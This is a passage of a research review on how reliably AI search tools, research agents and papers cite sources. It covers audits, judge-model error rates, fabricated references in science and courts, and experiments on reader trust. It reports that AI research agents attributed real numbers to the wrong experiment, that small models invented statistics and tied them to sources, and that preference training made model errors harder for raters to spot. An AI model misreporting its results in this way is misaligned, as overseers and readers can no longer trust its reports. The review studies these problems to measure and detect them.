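The 51.5% average doesn't describe any of these products well, because YouChat often gave no citations and the other three did much better. Annotators also rated YouChat's answers as the most helpful and Bing Chat's as the least. Four engines are too few to establish a general pattern, but Liu and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that Bing Chat copied more closely from its sources. When they asked it whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution. The cited pages supported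 these statements, but the statements didn't answer the question.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) audited three legal research tools. LexisNexis had advertised its tool's linked citations as "100% hallucination-free". The researchers registered 202 legal questions in advance and ran them in the spring of 2024. They scored every answer by hand instead of having the tools check themselves, because the task depends heavily on reading legal authorities correctly. A separate labeller agreed with the original verdict on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

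An answer failed if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. It was incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no citations for its main claims.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Failed | Failures among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

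Ask Practical Law AI failed about as rarely as Lexis+ AI, but mainly because most of its answers were incomplete. Westlaw's high failure rate may partly reflect the length of its answers, since a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. Its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

Many of the failures would have passed an existence check. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it cited a real case that another judge had decided. Westlaw cited a California case for the view that a ban on opening a grocery store was unenforceable. The trial court had ruled that way, but the cited opinion reversed that ruling. A support check that only matched words might also pass this citation, since an appeals court usually describes the ruling it is reversing.

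Westlaw also sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool writes its answer first and then adds citations, leaving out any case that Westlaw's database marks as overruled. If they are right, an automated check removed the citation but left the false claim, which made the claim harder for a lawyer to investigate.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with 22 broadcasters in 18 countries on the largest audit of AI assistants' news answers. Journalists assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs in 14 languages. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (EBU and BBC, 2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem of any kind and 31% had a significant problem with sources. Gemini had significant sourcing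 problems in 72% of its answers, while every other assistant had them in less than 25%. If each assistant gave about the same number of answers, the other three averaged roughly 17%.

These percentages come from 2,709 answers by the free versions of the assistants, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Assistants Show Significant Issues In 45% Of News Answers*, so they may not apply to paid versions. The 31% includes missing attributions as well as wrong ones, as DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* explains, so it isn't a rate of misattribution. The journalists also worked for organisations with a stake in how the assistants use their reporting.

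### Medical answers checked by a model

Liu and colleagues' annotators needed about four minutes for each answer that had citations, which makes a large audit expensive. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, automated the work with a program called SourceCheckup. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), an account of an earlier version by members of the same team, sets out the steps:

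1. The program generates medical questions from Mayo Clinic pages for patients, a reference work for doctors, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice.
2. A generator answers each question and supplies its sources.
3. The program splits the answer into individual statements.
4. GPT-4 compares each statement with the sources. The statement passes if at least one source anywhere in the answer supports it.

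In the 2025 version, Wu and colleagues tested seven models on 800 questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers contained at least one unsupported statement. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of answers were not fully supported. The same product can therefore look much better or worse depending on whether an audit counts statements or answers.

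Some of the errors could matter to a patient. In the earlier version, GPT-4 with web search recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, but cited a source that discussed only biphasic ones, which use lower currents. Support also varied with the type of question. Only 30% of the same system's answers to questions based on the Reddit forum were fully supported, although these questions are probably the closest to what patients ask.

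The researchers tested the checker by comparing its verdicts with those of doctors who had reviewed hundreds of statements. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but a checker could achieve it while being less accurate than a single doctor, because a consensus is more reliable than one doctor. Suppose each doctor is right 90% of the time, independently. Two doctors will agree on 82% of yes-or-no verdicts, while a checker that is right 85% of the time will agree with the majority of three doctors on 83%.

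False flags have a large effect on the rate for whole answers. If a checker wrongly flags 5% of good statements, independently, it will reject about 40% of flawless ten-statement answers. SourceCheckup's other likely errors make the products look better than they are. A statement passes if any source in the answer supports it, so the program misses citations attached to the wrong sentence. In the earlier version, GPT-4 also judged answers that GPT-4 had written, so it may have passed some of its own errors.

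Even when a checker correctly passes a citation, the source may not suit the reader's purpose. *When fluency outpaces provenance* (2026) treats suitability as a separate question that depends on factors such as the source's age, its study design and the patients it covers.

### How a judge's errors change the result

When a model gives the verdicts, the published rate depends on its errors as well as the product's. If *s* is the true share of citations with support, the measured share is:

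measured share = *s* × (1 − false-flag rate) + (1 − *s*) × false-pass rate

If 70% of the citations in a report were good, GPT-5.4-mini would mark 62% as good and GPT-OSS-120B would mark 38%, based on the error rates in Leung and colleagues' test of citation judges.

This affects how to read the May 2026 audit by Onweller and colleagues, who tested 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. A model that they don't name judged relevance and factual support. These are the results for seven of the models:

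| Model | Working links | Relevant pages | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For most of these models, citations nearly always lead to a real page on the right subject, but a reader would have to read the page closely to find out whether it supports the sentence. A check that only confirms the page exists would pass almost every citation and would hardly distinguish the best model from GPT-5 Mini.

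The figures for factual support are much less certain than those for links. Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by hand but don't report how often it agreed with people. If the judge made errors at the same rates as GPT-5.4-mini in Leung and colleagues' test, the true figure would be about 92% for Claude Opus 4.5, 15 points higher than the judge's figure, and about 50% for GPT-5.4, 2 points higher. But those rates come from a test with planted errors, and natural errors may be harder to catch. If the judge passed 40% of bad citations, the true figure for GPT-5.4 would be 18%.

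The judge can't have been as strict as GPT-OSS-120B, which flagged 47% of good citations, because even a flawless report would then have scored only 53%. It was probably still fairly strict, since it had to fail any uncertain case.

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the figures, because a judge with the same error rates for every model would shrink the differences between models without changing their order. The order could still change if the judge missed more errors in some models' output than in others', as the experiments on shared errors suggest it might.

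Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two of the agents could search or open a page:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Scores for links and topics stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the agents find good sources but mix up the facts when they have too many to combine. This is plausible, but the scoring method could cause part of the decline. The judge compares each sentence with one source at a time, so if a sentence combines facts from two pages, both citations fail even though the pages together support it. An agent that reads more pages will probably write more such sentences. GPT-5.4's starting figure of 78.6% may also come from a very small sample, since 11 good citations out of 14 would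 give the same percentage.

### Finding the agent that made the mistake

A research system usually consists of several agents. Searchers find and summarise pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (August 2026), Hirsch, Wan and colleagues traced errors in three open-source systems to the agents that introduced them.

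Their program starts with a sentence in the final report that needs a supporting citation but lacks one. GPT-5 mini searches everything the last agent received for passages that support the sentence. If it finds none, the agent made up the claim. If the only supporting passages had no citations, the agent relied on uncited material. If the passages had citations, the agent may have dropped some or all of them. If the agent made none of these mistakes, the program repeats the test on the agent that supplied the passages.

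| System | Sentences with cited support | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that were made-up claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

In the first two systems, most of the faulty sentences agreed with the material the agent had received, but the systems had lost their citations. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of web pages. A developer could fix many of these errors by keeping better track of the sources. More seriously, TrajectoryKit, which uses a small model for every role, often invented precise statistics and attached them to sources that didn't contain them.

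The program may attribute too large a share of the errors to the orchestrator. It checks the orchestrator first and stops at the first error it finds, so a false flag or a small mistake there ends the search before it reaches any larger error made earlier. GPT-5 mini's verdict matched the human one on only 76% of the 50 sentences that people also judged. When Hirsch and colleagues tested AI-Q's agents separately, the researcher agents made mistakes in 71% of sampled sentences and the orchestrator in 31%.

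Two small changes to AI-Q each seemed to raise the share of sentences with cited support from about 65% to 70%, while the quality of the reports stayed about the same. One change gave the orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researchers' notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. The gain is uncertain because these figures have standard errors of 3 to 4 points.

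### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

AI agents also run experiments and write papers about them. The numbers in such a paper come from a file of results, which readers usually can't consult easily. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, examined papers from a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on 15 research problems. The benchmark's judge, GPT-6 Astra, had passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity.

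In a study published in October 2026, researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of the 211 that reported results, 158 came from the right place in the agent's files and 53 did not. Of those 53, 6 were missing from the files and 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. After the researchers adjusted for how they chose the sample, misattributed numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones. One paper on quantum computing gave 1.57 as the factor by which a method increased the number of operations, but in the agent's files 1.57 was the time in seconds that a step had taken.

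The most obvious automated check, which looks for the number anywhere in the files, is almost useless against this kind of error. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a better one that uses no language model. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels on the matching value in the files, then repeats the comparison with up to ten slightly different numbers. It certifies the number only if the labels match well enough and none of the altered numbers scores as high. They also asked Claude Opus 5.5 to judge each number from the three closest matches this program had found. The table covers the 129 numbers that they hadn't used to tune any method:

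| Checker | Good numbers passed (of 94) | Bad numbers passed (of 35) | Signal value of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number appears anywhere | 94 | 33 | 1.1 |
| Rule-based program | 51 | 6 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 11 | 3.1 |
| Program and Claude both pass | 51 | 1 | 19 |

If the program and Claude made errors independently, about two of the bad numbers would get past both. One did, which is roughly consistent with independence. This is much better than the panels of language models in the earlier experiments, where a second model often repeated the first one's mistakes. The 19 is a rough figure, because one more false pass would halve it. But the result suggests a simple program can be a more useful second checker than another language model of similar accuracy.

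The program's flags are weak evidence that an agent misreported a result. It failed to certify 72 of the 129 numbers, but 43 of those 72 were good. Treating every flag as an error would therefore greatly overstate how often agents misreport their results.

False flags also complicate the comparison of agents. Across 99 submissions, the program certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, compared with 8% to 17% for the other seven agents. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are, since in their labelled sample the program recognised about half of the good numbers whether or not Sol had written them. But a program that recognised only half of the good numbers couldn't certify 76% of any agent's numbers, so it must recognise a larger share in some agents' papers, perhaps because those agents label their files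 more clearly.

The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the submissions on integrity, using the same rubric as GPT-6 Astra. Claude passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. Both judges ranked OpenAI's agents first, so GPT-6 Astra's ranking probably wasn't just a preference for its own company's work. A submission fails if it misses any single criterion, so a slightly stricter judge can produce a much lower pass rate.

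### Problems outside the citations

An answer can have good citations and still mislead the reader about what matters in the sources. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three AI tools 102 articles that mentioned a weather pattern and asked how important the pattern was to each article. The tools correctly identified all 18 articles that discussed it substantially, but they also labelled as substantial 40% to 79% of the 84 that mentioned it only in passing. A support check would accept a citation to one of these mislabelled articles, because the article does mention the pattern. Two experts also read literature reviews by the three tools, without knowing which tool had written each one, and found them largely accurate but not very insightful.

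Some errors come from choosing the wrong source. In *CryptoAnalystBench*, Eswaran, Golev and colleagues (2026) studied long answers to real users' questions about cryptocurrencies, where the figures can change within hours. Human annotators identified seven types of error that neither an automated citation check nor a model judge's quality scores reliably caught. After the researchers revised the judge's rubric, it reliably identified critical failures, although its exact scores still didn't match the annotators'. One difficulty in answering such questions is reconciling sources that disagree, sometimes because one is out of date. If an agent accurately reports last week's price from a page it cites, the citation will pass a support check, even if the agent also retrieved today's price and ignored it.

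## Screening of references in journals, conferences and courts

Some conferences and publishers now check whether the references in papers exist, and authors can lose a publication over the result. Researchers have also run such checks on millions of published papers to estimate how many contain fabricated references.

### How common fabricated references are

The best-known audit is a letter in *The Lancet* by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. They examined about 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 in PubMed Central, a free archive of journal articles. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. For each reference with a usable identifier, a program fetched the record under that identifier and compared it with the reference. If they didn't match, the program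 applied several filters and then searched four databases for the title. It counted a reference as fabricated only if none of the four listed it.

The program found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, about one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the figure was one in 458, and for papers from the opening seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two. In one paper on a surgical technique, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

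These counts are probably much too low. The papers had 125.6 million references, and the program skipped about 28 million that had no usable identifier. Invented papers may be especially common among those, because they have no real identifier. Practical Neurology also points out that the researchers estimated that 91% of the flagged references were fabricated, but did not estimate how many fabricated references the program missed.

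Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated how many references were fabricated without classifying each one. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and a sample of PubMed Central. Some titles always fail to match because the work is obscure or the software misread the reference. The share of unmatched titles was fairly stable until late 2022, so the researchers used it as a baseline and attributed any later excess to fabrication. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

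Both audits cover PubMed Central, but their estimates there differ by a factor of about 20. The *Lancet* audit found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. It checked about 39 references per paper, so this is roughly 0.013% of references, compared with 0.27% in the other audit. The references that Topaz's program skipped could explain much of the gap. But the higher figure also depends on the baseline staying constant. If authors now cite more real works that databases don't cover, the method would count the increase as fabrication. Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, which supports their explanation but doesn't confirm the exact size of the effect.

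*GhostCite*, one of several audits in computer science, covered 56,381 papers from eight AI and security venues and found invalid references in 604 of them (1.07%). The share averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. Most of the earlier period predates ChatGPT, so ordinary carelessness probably accounts for some of the invalid references.

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from six computational linguistics conferences. The share with at least one fabricated reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) found only 30 fabricated references among 113,588, but all 30 were in papers from 2025 and 2026. At the field's main conference, the number rose from 3 to 17 in a year.

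Two audits of the AI conference NeurIPS 2025 show how much the measured rate of fabricated references depends on the method. GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, scanned 4,841 accepted papers and had people check the results. It reported 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) later classified these references by type. But *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found that about 5% of papers at the same conference had at least two likely fabricated references.

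Different definitions don't obviously explain the gap between the two audits, because both count real papers cited with the wrong authors. A small error rate in the automated checks by Russinovich and colleagues could account for much of it. If a program wrongly flagged 0.7% of correct references at random, about 5% of papers with 50 correct references would get two or more flags. A constant error rate would not explain why the researchers saw increases at several venues after ChatGPT appeared, so the trend is more reliable than the 5% figure.

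### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a tool catches every fabricated reference and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. It would be far better than the existence tools that Badalova and Mayr tested. On the 125.6 million references in the *Lancet* papers, it would raise about 1.26 million false flags and 4,046 correct ones, so only 0.3% of its flags would be right. For at least half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than one good reference in 31,000.

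The share of a tool's flags that are correct depends on how common fabrication is. For the same tool, it would be 21% at the 0.27% rate that Zhao and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central, and 66% at the SSRN rate of 1.91%.

An editor who checks one paper at a time has the same problem. This tool would have about a 40% chance of falsely flagging at least one reference in a paper with 50 good references, so an editor who rejected every flagged paper would reject many honest papers.

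Large audits run a quick test on every reference and slower tests on those that fail. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the first search failed to match 4.9% of references. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources, leaving 2.33% unmatched. Cleaning up badly extracted titles and searching again reduced this to 1.54%, and a Google Scholar search reduced it further. The *Lancet* audit used stricter filters. If 91% of its 4,046 flags were correct, the program wrongly flagged about 360 of 97.1 million references, or one in 270,000.

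The computer science audits used people for the last stage:

| Audit | References searched | Flagged for people to check | Confirmed | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GhostCite* | 2.2 million | 2,530 references | 739 | 29% |
| Sakai and colleagues | 741,656 | 2,950 papers | 295 | 10% |
| Denny and colleagues | 113,588 | 464 references | 30 | 6% |

This work is slow. For *GhostCite*, 16 people needed about a month to check 2,530 references.

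The number of flags in a paper can help organisers decide which papers to check first. In the computational linguistics audit, 5% of papers with one flag contained a fabricated reference, compared with 41% of those with three flags and 77% of those with four or more. An organiser who checked only papers with four or more flags would have 77 to check instead of 2,950, but would find only 59 of the 295 papers with fabricated references.

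Denny and colleagues recorded why so many suspicious references were legitimate. In one group of 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's records, 229 were correct in the paper and wrong only in the publisher's data. In one record, for example, the surname "Chesñevar" was split in two. Another 188 were acceptable variants, and 150 were reports by working groups and committees, which people cite in many different ways.

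Leaving out the human stage can produce alarming numbers. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, checked 5,514 references in 50 surveys of AI research and called 17% of them "phantom". But 78.5% of the phantoms were probably real papers that the software had failed to match because of garbled text. Only 48 references, or 0.9% of the total, looked like pure inventions. İlter later retitled the paper *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

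### What the filters miss

Strict filters also let some fabricated references through. Of the 30 that Denny and colleagues confirmed, 17 combined a real title with at least some invented authors. One credited "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be" to three well-known scholars who didn't write it. A search that compares only titles would pass all 17. A check that only follows links would miss other cases, such as a reference Ansari describes from the NeurIPS papers, which has a working arXiv number that leads to a different paper by different people.

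The databases are becoming less reliable. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a paper on attacking language models, but as far as they could establish, the paper does not exist. At least two papers cite it. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so a fabricated reference could pass this check once enough authors had copied it. They also found a growing number of references that match no real publication but already appear in other papers' reference lists. The experiments on shared errors had the same weakness, because their register of internet standards was incomplete.

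Polluted databases make it harder to decide who is at fault. An author may have imported the reference from Google Scholar without using a language model. That author still hasn't read the paper, but the reference isn't evidence that AI wrote the text.

### What conferences do about it

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) took one of the toughest positions. Reviewers for its 2026 conference found many nonexistent references, and the organisers rejected the submissions containing them. Software then checked the final versions of accepted papers, and senior organisers reviewed every flag. In its *Statement on Desk Rejecting Papers with Hallucinated References*, ACL (2026) announced that it had found nonexistent references in more than 100 accepted papers and was rejecting all of those papers. It rejected them whether a person or a language model had produced the reference, on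 the grounds that authors must confirm every source they cite. A later update requires the rejected papers to go through the normal resubmission process.

ACL does not name the software. David Jurgens, one of the four chairs who signed the statement, wrote HalRef, which flagged most of the good references in the test by Badalova and Mayr. If ACL used a tool like that, the human reviewers must have separated most of the good references from the bad.

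Careful reviewers could still wrongly accuse some authors. Sakai and colleagues extracted 192,245 references from the papers at ACL's 2025 conference and found fabricated ones in 86 papers. If software wrongly flagged 1% of those references, reviewers would have about 1,900 false flags to check. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of these, the conference could reject up to 19 honest papers along with the 86. Requiring a second person to confirm each case would help, but less so if both people search the same databases. The ACL statement doesn't set out an appeals process, which would help protect authors who cite theses, reports or other works that are hard to find online.

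Other conferences have adopted similar rules. The call for papers for EMNLP 2026, another large computational linguistics conference, warns that organisers may reject submissions with hallucinated citations. They may also bar all the authors from the 2026 and 2027 conferences, according to LINGUIST List's *2026 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (Hungary)*. Paperpal's *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells writing tools, reports that EMNLP rejected 258 papers over their references.

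EACL, the European computational linguistics conference, has arranged for GPTZero to check the references in every paper submitted for 2027. GPTZero's head told Fortune (2026) that ICLR, a major AI conference, had also hired the company to check submissions during peer review. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* reports that ICLR and NeurIPS treat fabricated references as grounds for rejection or retraction.

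Researchers disagree about whether such penalties are fair. Sakai and colleagues argued a few months before ACL's decision that a few fabricated references should usually lead to a request for correction, and that authors should get a tool to check their papers before submission. They also opposed punishing authors whose papers were already published, since those papers had been accepted for their contributions. ACL's approach gives authors a stronger reason to check, but they can lose a sound paper over a reference that didn't affect the results.

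On arXiv, Zhao and colleagues found that last authors on papers with fabricated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. Fabricated references were also more common in papers by small teams. Giving these authors a free check before submission would probably prevent many of the errors. Russinovich and colleagues put the cost of one large scan at about four cents per paper.

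### Journals and preprint servers

Journals have been slower to act on published papers. When Topaz and colleagues finished their audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

Publishers also differ in how they treat new submissions. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends a paper back to its authors if it contains suspect references. It usually rejects the paper if suspect references make up more than a small proportion of the total or seriously affect the paper's integrity. PLOS was still exploring systematic screening. It doesn't automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent.

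In a commentary on the *Lancet* audit, two former journal editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argued that journals should retract any paper with a fabricated reference. Topaz favours retraction only when the fabricated references are central to the conclusions, and correction when one or two are incidental. Topaz's approach seems more proportionate, but someone must judge what each reference contributes to the paper, which an existence check can't do.

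Preprint servers post papers without peer review, so screening depends on moderators. Zhao and colleagues had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected. By August 2025, fabricated references were 4.5 times as common in these as in accepted manuscripts, although arXiv's moderation isn't designed to check references. Because moderators accept far more papers than they reject, an estimated 78.8% of the fabricated references still got through. According to Denny and colleagues, arXiv has since proposed long bans for authors who submit fabricated references.

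Journal review removes few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references and estimated that 85% of the fabricated references remained.

### Courts

A false citation is more likely to be caught in a court filing, because the other side has a reason to look it up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, the airline's lawyers couldn't find several of the decisions that the plaintiff's lawyers had cited. ChatGPT turned out to have invented six of the cited decisions. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the decisions after the court questioned them.

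One of the lawyers had tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was. He had the generator check its own output without consulting an outside source. A search of any legal database would have exposed the error.

In May 2023, a few weeks before the fine, Judge Brantley Starr of the federal court in northern Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output against printed law reports or traditional legal databases. The rule makes lawyers responsible for the check and requires it before filing, when it takes the least effort.

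Fines and certification rules have not ended AI errors in court filings. Zhao and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report from April 2026 in which a leading law firm blamed AI hallucinations for errors in a filing. They suspect that fabricated citations are more common in legal filings than in science because law has less infrastructure for checking them. This is debatable, since databases of court decisions are extensive and opponents have an incentive to use them. Citations to real decisions that don't support the argument are harder to catch, such as the wrong-page citations that models often accepted in Verma's test.

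### Whether screening has changed what authors do

None of these audits compares a conference or journal before and after it began screening, so it is still unclear whether screening reduces fabrication. The available counts don't show an obvious fall, but they aren't comparable from year to year. Sakai and colleagues found 86 affected papers at ACL in 2025, and the organisers found more than 100 in 2026, even after reviewers had removed others. At EMNLP, the numbers were 154 in 2025 and, if Paperpal's report is right, 258 in 2026. Sakai and colleagues looked only for references that mentioned arXiv or an ACL conference, and the organisers may have searched more thoroughly.

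A fall in published fabrications wouldn't prove that screening deters authors from submitting them. If a conference removes every paper with a fabricated reference, none will appear in its proceedings, even if authors submit as many as before. To test for deterrence, organisers would need to publish the percentage of submissions with fabricated references, using the same method each year. If that percentage fell from 2% before screening was introduced to 1% afterwards, a comparison of about 2,300 submissions from each period would have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Several of these conferences are large enough for that.

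Screening could also lead authors to replace fabricated references with misattributed ones. An author whose reference fails an existence check might look for a source that supports the claim, or might ask a language model for any real paper on the subject, and either would pass the check. Zhao and colleagues believe that citing real sources for claims they don't support is already more common than fabrication, but their method can't detect it.

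Such a shift would be hard to detect with ordinary audits because misattributions were common before AI. Suppose that 14.5% of references misrepresent their source, as in Mogull's review, and that 0.4% are fabricated. If authors replaced every fabricated reference with a misattribution, the error rate among references to real sources would rise only to about 14.9%. Researchers would have to check more than 120,000 references from each period by hand to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

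Following the flagged references individually would be much easier. Researchers whose papers ACL rejected have to remove the nonexistent references before they resubmit. Someone could compare the two versions of each paper and read the works cited in their place. This would require access to both versions, and Sakai and colleagues note that conferences often can't even confirm whether authors made the corrections that reviewers requested.

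## Experiments on how readers use citations and verdicts

A chatbot's answer usually goes straight to the reader, without the kind of review that lets a conference reject a paper over a bad reference. Better citations will improve what readers believe only if readers trust good citations more than bad ones. Several experiments have tested this by varying the citations, or a checker's verdict on the answer, and recording what people trusted, accepted or opened.

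### Trust in good and bad citations

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their choice. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links from a Google search for the answer, while others got random links from earlier participants' questions. On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

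Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but their figures support this only weakly. In their regression, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.27 points less, a gain of only about 0.1. They compared random citations with no citations only for answers whose citations someone had checked, and found no significant difference. Their analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

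The 0.27-point penalty for random citations is also hard to explain. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over it. They did this for about a tenth of the cited answers, so for the rest they couldn't tell random links from relevant ones. To account for the whole penalty, trust in the checked answers would have had to fall by nearly 3 points, but checked answers with random links still averaged 7.55. Much of the penalty may be due to a chance difference between the two groups.

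In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment with 4,927 Americans. Each participant read answers, mostly taken from Google's AI Overviews, to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, and rated the answers on a 7-point scale. Adding references raised trust by 0.09 points. Replacing one reference with an invalid one lowered trust by 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant.

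This is good evidence that people overlook broken links, which made up most of the invalid ones. It is much weaker evidence about misattributions, because the bad link led to a real but irrelevant page in only two of the seven answers used for this comparison. The estimate for those two is so imprecise that such links could have lowered trust by as much as 0.14 points, which is more than having references raised it.

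### How often people check

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people checked the citations of 193 out of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and 42% of those who saw citations checked at least once. These figures may overstate checking, because they count any movement of the mouse over a citation. People gave lower ratings to the answers they checked, but this doesn't show that checking reduced their trust. They may have checked those answers because they already doubted them.

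Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 undergraduates use nine AI systems and judge the accuracy of the answers. Hover and click rates for references were below 25% for every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Twelve students are too few to compare the systems, but the low rates are striking because the students had been asked to judge accuracy.

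People describe themselves as more careful than the experiments suggest. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American users of AI chatbots, and about 95% said they verify answers at least some of the time. This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments, since someone who checks one answer in ten could truthfully say this.

Spending longer on an answer may not help much either. Li and Aral found that people spent about six seconds longer per question when the answer had references. They spent the most time on their first question, but an invalid link in that answer didn't significantly reduce their trust in it.

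In the formal models, a low detection rate can keep senders honest if readers punish the lies they discover. Ding and colleagues tested for this and found that trust did not fall significantly on the questions after a reader checked a random citation. Readers made so few checks that the study could have missed a small fall. But individual readers don't seem to deter senders much, which leaves deterrence to editors, courts and others who can impose a penalty.

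### Explanations that don't expose errors

A chatbot can also explain its answer, which gives the reader something to check without opening a source. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), Zhu, Truong and colleagues measured how well such explanations help raters tell right answers from wrong ones, which they call error verifiability. They divided answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly without the explanation. They then calculated the share of correct judgments in each group when raters saw the explanation, and averaged the four shares to get the score. A rater who accepts every answer gets 1 on both groups of right answers and 0 on both groups of wrong ones, for a score of 0.5.

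Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to score lower, mainly because raters missed more of their errors. Training on preferences had a similar effect. On school mathematics problems, raters who saw one small model's explanations caught 72% of the errors they had previously missed. After preference training, the figure fell to 60%.

One possible reason is that stronger models write more convincingly. Another is that they fail mostly on harder questions, where mistakes are harder for anyone to spot. Grouping answers by the rater's first judgment only partly corrects for this.

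The raters in these comparisons were language models, so the finding about stronger models may not hold for people. Zhu and colleagues also tested 19 students on competition mathematics. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without an explanation and 80.9% with one. Each figure comes from about 150 judgments, so the difference is about four judgments and could easily be chance.

Adding outside information to the explanations consistently helped the AI raters, while rewriting them in a clearer style or a less confident tone did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each factual claim in an explanation, and another model inserted notes beside the doubtful ones. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09 in all six comparisons. So a checker's notes can help a rater find errors, at least when the rater is another model and the checker is much stronger than the generator.

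### When readers see a verdict

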